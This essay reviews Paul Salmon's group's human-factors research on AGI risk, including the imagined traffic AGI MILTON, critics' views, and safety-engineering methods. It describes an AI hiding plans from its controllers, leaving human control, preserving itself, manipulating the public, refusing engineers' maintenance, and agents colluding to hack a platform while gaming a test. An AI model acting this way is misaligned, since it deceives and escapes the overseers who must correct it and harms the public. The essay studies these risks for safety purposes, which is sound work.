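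In *Summoning the demon?* (2023), Read, Salmon and colleagues used three methods to study an AGI-run combat drone and reported the same main finding. The same eight people wrote all three drone papers, so the papers should count as one piece of evidence.

It is also limited evidence, because the drone was imaginary. The team could list ways it might fail but could not measure how likely any of them was. An air force could use the list to check for failures its designers had overlooked, but not to decide whether to spend its money on preventing enfeeblement or on preventing the drone from ignoring civilians.

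### A road network run by AGI

In the road study, McLean, Salmon and six colleagues imagined MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), a government-owned AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. Its goals are to make the roads safer, more efficient, cleaner and more economical. It controls self-driving vehicles, signs, cameras and other equipment, but people still drive some cars. A team of technicians and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

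The researchers developed this world in three online workshops, using Work Domain Analysis. Six of them then spent two days drawing the EAST networks, which contained five main tasks, 33 agents and 41 pieces of information. The agents included cyclists, the police, insurers, phone apps and MILTON itself. Next, one analyst went through the links and recorded what would happen if each piece of information failed to pass along them. A second analyst checked the work, and the rest of the team reviewed it.

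One of the risks concerns MILTON's plans. The 33 agents include the human controllers, who have to oversee MILTON, so the team drew a link between them and MILTON. Through this link, the controllers should receive information about MILTON's plans, its behaviour and the reasons for its decisions. The analyst then considered what would happen if the plans did not arrive. The controllers would not know what MILTON planned to do and could not check it against what they had programmed, so they might lose control of MILTON. The team classified this under the risk that MILTON removes itself from human control.

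Most of the risks are more ordinary. For example, if vehicle manufacturers don't receive crash data, they can't use it to design safer cars. McLean and colleagues found 363 risks in all, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. One risk can belong to several kinds, so the totals given here for each kind add up to more than 363.

| Kind of risk | From links between tasks | From links between agents | Total |
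|---|---|---|---|
| Road safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaving human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers depend on how finely the team drew its networks. The team listed drivers of ordinary, semi-autonomous and fully connected vehicles as separate agents, and the safety total would have been lower if it had treated them as one. The numbers also don't measure how dangerous the risks are, so three risks of self-preservation could matter more than all 132 risks to efficiency.

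The authors' "core finding" has a similar problem. They report that missing information would stop MILTON, the road system or both from learning and improving, and they coded 362 of the 363 risks this way. But the method works by withholding information from something that needs it, so it could hardly have produced any other result.

The public relations risks are more interesting because a traffic engineer might not have thought of them. If MILTON doesn't tell people how well it is doing, they may stop trusting it, and a government might then have to switch off a working system.

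The most alarming possibilities in the study involved working communication links rather than broken ones. MILTON would have no direct line to pedestrians or cyclists and would have to reach them through apps and social media. McLean and colleagues suggest that it might use these to campaign against human drivers, whom it would treat as a source of crashes. It might also lobby governments or persuade insurers to raise drivers' premiums. An analyst who checks only whether messages arrive will miss misleading ones.

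MILTON might also hide its plans or a rise in crashes from its controllers, to avoid losing some of its freedom. The authors therefore want the controllers to be able to see what MILTON knows, what it is simulating and what it plans to do. This applies the idea of distributed situation awareness from Salmon's thesis to AGI. The thesis left open whether a device could be "aware" of anything, and the road study simply lists "AGI awareness" among the 41 pieces of information. That may be enough for design purposes, since a controller needs to know what data MILTON is using, whether or not this counts as awareness.

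The researchers acknowledge gaps in their study. They left out the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, including cyberattacks, and all links between agents other than MILTON, such as those between drivers and self-driving cars. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. The researchers say that they had to imagine a system because AGI did not exist, that members of the team had developed the methods and knew road safety well, and that no outside experts were available because, as far as they knew, nobody was building an AGI to manage traffic.

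They are right that waiting for a real system would defeat the purpose. Their point about experts is less convincing, because traffic-control engineers and AI safety researchers exist and could have judged whether MILTON was plausible. Outsiders would have been particularly useful because the team drew on its own 2021 review when it built the networks. Loss of human control was one of the six categories in that review, so its reappearance in the road study partly reflects a concern the team already had.

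A second team could also repeat the analysis from the same description of MILTON. Its list of risks might be quite different, because experts agreed only to a limited extent in the group's own tests on past accidents.

The project aimed to design and test controls, but the 2024 drone paper and the road study both describe developing them as work still to be done. McLean and colleagues suggest a few controls, such as minimum and maximum priorities to settle conflicts between MILTON's tasks, and human oversight of its reasoning when data are missing, but they did not test them.

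## What does he argue about AI risk, and who disagrees?

Salmon thinks an AGI could cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what people designed it to do. He made this claim in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), written with Chris Baber and eight others. In February 2025, he wrote about AI risk again in *Nobody wants to talk about AI safety*, an article for The Conversation that his university republished as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*. He had just attended a safety conference in Paris where Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent AI researchers spoke.

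### The argument

Salmon worries that an AGI could cause harm without malfunctioning or being given a harmful goal, and that it could be far more intelligent than its supervisors, who might not be able to step in. Suppose a government tells an AGI to prevent power cuts. The AGI might refuse to let engineers take a worn line out of service because that would cut off a suburb for an afternoon, and a month later the line starts a bushfire. Salmon compares AGI to a new species and complains that developers are pressing on without asking what could go wrong.

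Salmon argues that making the AGI itself safe would not be enough, because safety also depends on how it interacts with people, organisations and other machines. For example, a supermarket's AI might order more rice whenever the price rises, while the wholesaler's AI raises the price whenever orders rise. Each works as designed, but together they could keep pushing up the price until somebody notices.

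He also doesn't think a law would be enough. He calls the European Union's AI Act a step in the right direction, but he also wants codes of practice, training, performance checks and incident reporting, among other controls. Because these controls have to exist before AGI does, he wants HFE specialists to work with developers now, on tasks ranging from control room layout to emergency procedures.

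The weakest step in his argument is the last, that HFE is the discipline best placed to design the controls. AGI could be dangerous, and controls urgent, even if another discipline were better suited to the work. In *Paul Matthew Salmon*, an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, he calls HFE the key to managing these risks. His group has not yet tested any AGI controls, so this is more a hope than a finding. In the 2025 article he argues for systems thinking without mentioning HFE, and that case is easier to accept.

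He also overstates his point when he writes that people should manage interactions "instead of" controlling individual components. A well-behaved AI will have fewer harmful interactions, and his own AGI project included controls inside the machine. Later in the article he more sensibly asks for controls on both the AI and the interactions.

### Ten answers to three questions

For the 2023 paper, each of the ten authors answered three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing and running it, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. They wrote independently, with a guideline of 500 words for all three answers. Salmon collected the answers and wrote the introduction and summary. The authors allowed only minor changes to the answers, such as correcting typos, so their disagreements remain in the paper.

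Seven of the ten, including Salmon, had already written about AGI together in various combinations. Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings had not, and they were the most sceptical.

Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines at Arizona State University, denied that AGI is possible. She argued that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that nobody can replicate a person in a machine. She would rather have narrow AI that does one job reliably, and compared it to a dog that can sniff out drugs or bombs but not both. Her argument is a good objection to copying the human mind, but Salmon's group defines AGI by what it can do, so a machine could qualify without resembling a person. The comparison with dogs is also less convincing now that a single AI model can write software, prove theorems and draft a contract. In his 2025 article, Salmon accepts that AGI may never arrive, but says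 that people who dismiss it as science fiction fail to take the worst risks seriously.

Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was more worried about people who thought AGI already existed or was only a few years away. She pointed to Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat because the car seemed able to drive itself. She called ChatGPT brittle and often wrong, and expected that someone would eventually die after following its medical advice.

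Salmon later accepted much of this. In his 2025 article, he blames existing AI for fatal road and aviation crashes, among other harms, and he wants people to manage present systems as well as future ones. But he isn't reassured by the possibility that a chatbot might not be truly intelligent, because an AI that deceives people or hacks a computer does the same damage either way.

Baber rejected alignment, the attempt to make an AI's goals match human values, as a solution to the risks of AGI. Alignment usually treats values as utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is, which an AI might infer by watching what people do. Baber doubted that anyone can express human values this way clearly and consistently. A family deciding where an ageing parent should live, for instance, has to talk it through, and the answer depends on the parent, the money and who lives nearby. He wanted AI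 to learn from the consequences of actions in context. This is still a direction for research rather than a method, and it leaves open how a developer would check that the AI had learned the right lesson. Salmon did not respond to the objection directly, but it weakens his position less than that of someone who relies on alignment alone, because he also wants controls outside the machine.

Hancock doubted that HFE would have much influence. He wrote that companies adopt it when it helps profits and drop it when it threatens them, and that professional standards take too long to keep up with AGI. The slow uptake of HET, the pilot-error method, gives his view some support. Salmon was more optimistic because he saw growing awareness of HFE's role. The Future of Life Institute had also just proposed a six-month pause in large AI experiments. Salmon hoped developers would accept it, which would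 give HFE specialists time to get involved, but the developers did not.

Even Salmon's closest colleagues had doubts about the tools of human factors and ergonomics (HFE). Gemma Read thought that many traditional HFE concepts could become redundant, since a superintelligent AGI would probably design its own interfaces and people might be unable to use them to supervise it. Scott McLean pointed out that most HFE methods take a long time and produce a static picture, whereas an AGI would keep changing. He wanted to combine these methods with computer simulations. Salmon answered that specialists should consider the whole range of HFE concepts, but urgently needed to work out which to use and when. He and Read agreed that concepts covering the whole system would be critical.

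In the summary, Salmon and colleagues report a "clear consensus" that AGI could significantly threaten human health and wellbeing. This overstates Cooke's agreement. She thought that AGI was impossible and that, if it did arrive, its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media. A table in the paper summarizes her view of the risks only as "malicious use", so anyone who reads only the table will miss her main objection.

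The paper appeared in *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Manufacturing and Service Industries*, as did Salmon and colleagues' 2021 paper on the fictional AGI Prometheus. Salmon is now the journal's editor-in-chief, according to HFES Europe's *Paul Salmon*. That profile gives no starting date, so it doesn't show whether he was editor when the journal accepted either paper.

### Sceptics outside the group

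The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which has over 3,000 members, holds a view closer to Cummings's than to Salmon's. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), it calls AI too unreliable for work on which lives depend. It asks the US Congress to ban AI from critical uses in defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport unless the AI has passed careful tests and has suitable safeguards. One such safeguard is that the AI must show people its goals, its current state and what it is about to do.

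McLean's team wanted much the same information for the people supervising MILTON, their imagined traffic AGI. A designer can therefore use some of the same controls whether the AI is too weak or too strong. But tests that should reveal an AI too weak for the job may miss one that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Others doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence at all. In October 2025, The Conversation asked five experts for its article *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, and three answered no. One of them, the digital ethics lecturer Simon Coghlan, said there was little evidence of a devastating superintelligence coming any time soon. Five people are too few to show what experts generally think.

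Salmon and many others co-wrote a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts. The experts judged AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). This collective result doesn't show how Salmon himself ranked the risks.

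The debate reached a much wider public in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation online. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people learned for the first time that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. That month Nick Jennings, an AI researcher and the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, argued in *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies* that dividing the future into utopia and catastrophe was unhelpful. In October he objected that people were treating a possibility as a probability.

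Jennings was not replying to Salmon, and the objection doesn't refute him. Salmon gave no odds in his 2023 answers or his 2025 article. His case is more like the case for a fire escape, which is worth having even if the building will probably never burn. But deciding how much to spend on safety requires some estimate of how likely a disaster is, and Salmon's group has no such estimate for AGI.

### Dates for AGI

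Salmon's group has been inconsistent about when AGI might arrive. McLean and colleagues called it "imminent" in the abstract of their road study, but elsewhere the group put its arrival at 2050. In the 2023 paper, Neville Stanton cited predictions ranging from 50 years to never, and McLean thought AGI might be possible but was still a long way off. In February 2025, Salmon wrote that it would probably come "sooner than we think".

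Current forecasts are much earlier than 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, the 2050 date will have been more than 20 years too late.

If AGI arrives sooner, Salmon's call for controls becomes more urgent, but his way of developing them becomes less practical, because three years of funding were not enough to produce tested ones. With only a year or two left, a government would mostly have to adapt controls it already understands, such as compulsory testing and incident reporting, and use the group's studies to look for gaps.

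### The agents that found each other

In his 2025 article, Salmon warned that interactions between AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, would become more important and that researchers had studied them little. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

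In *An AI system 'escaped' during a test and hacked a company*, Oli Buckley rejects the popular story of self-aware machines breaking free. He points out that OpenAI had put highly capable models into a test that encouraged them to find and exploit weaknesses. This correction is useful, but it fits Salmon's argument quite well, because Salmon never claimed that an AI has to be self-aware to be dangerous. The agents did the kind of thing the test encouraged, but against a target outside the test.

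The case supports Salmon's warning, although the warning was too general to count as a prediction. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed what they did together.

OpenAI's problem is more awkward for his group's methods. It was a connection that was not supposed to exist, and with EAST Broken Links an analyst can break only the connections already on the diagram. An analyst working from the official design would have had no link to break. The road study covered only MILTON's own links with other agents, so it could not have found collusion between, say, two companies' self-driving cars. To catch such cases, the group would have to add connections that nobody intended and ask what might pass along them.

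### Do AI safety researchers use these methods?

In 2023 Salmon felt that people in AI safety didn't fully understand what human factors and ergonomics (HFE) specialists do. Some AI safety researchers now use a method he recommended, though his group did not invent it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed the approach behind STPA, and safety specialists in other industries have used it for decades.

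An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Finally, the analyst looks for control actions that would be unsafe and works out how they could happen.

A control system can fail even when every part works. In a home heating system, the thermostat is the controller, the boiler carries out its commands, the room is what it controls, and a sensor measures the temperature. If a lamp warms the sensor, the thermostat will switch off the heating while the room is still cold.

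Barrett and colleagues provide prompts for finding similar failures when AI is part of the loop. They try the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Supervisors who saw only the conversations an agent had flagged could not know what it had missed.

The method is based on a view Salmon shares, that a system can become unsafe through interactions between its components even when each one does its job. But Barrett and colleagues studied a simple type of control system and left more complex ones for later, including those with several AI agents, AI that improves itself, or no single controller. They call the method's use on AGI an open question. Salmon worries most about these cases, so the paper is better evidence that safety engineering can help with present AI than that it can control AGI.

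They also mention two other 2025 studies, by Mylius and Ayvali, that applied STPA to AI systems. More than one team is therefore interested in the method, but a few papers don't show that AI companies have adopted it, let alone EAST or Net-HARMS.

Policy advisers have shown some interest too. At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), a speaker named Behrend described a study in which team members became worse at collaborating after they started using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. A safety test of Alexa alone would not have revealed this.

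Salmon acknowledged in 2023 that HFE specialists could not solve the problem by talking only to each other. In the same paper, Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo went further and wanted HFE students to take AI courses and researchers to publish where computer scientists would read them. The group published its 2021 review in an AI journal, but it published the Prometheus paper, the road study and the ten-author paper in ergonomics journals.

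Salmon also does research closer to what Cooke and Burns asked for. He leads an A$603,000 project on how to design teams of people and AI, with researchers from Arizona State and Rice universities, according to Technology Decisions' *UniSC researchers to explore human–AI teamwork*. Such teams already exist, unlike MILTON, so the researchers can check their predictions against what people and machines do.
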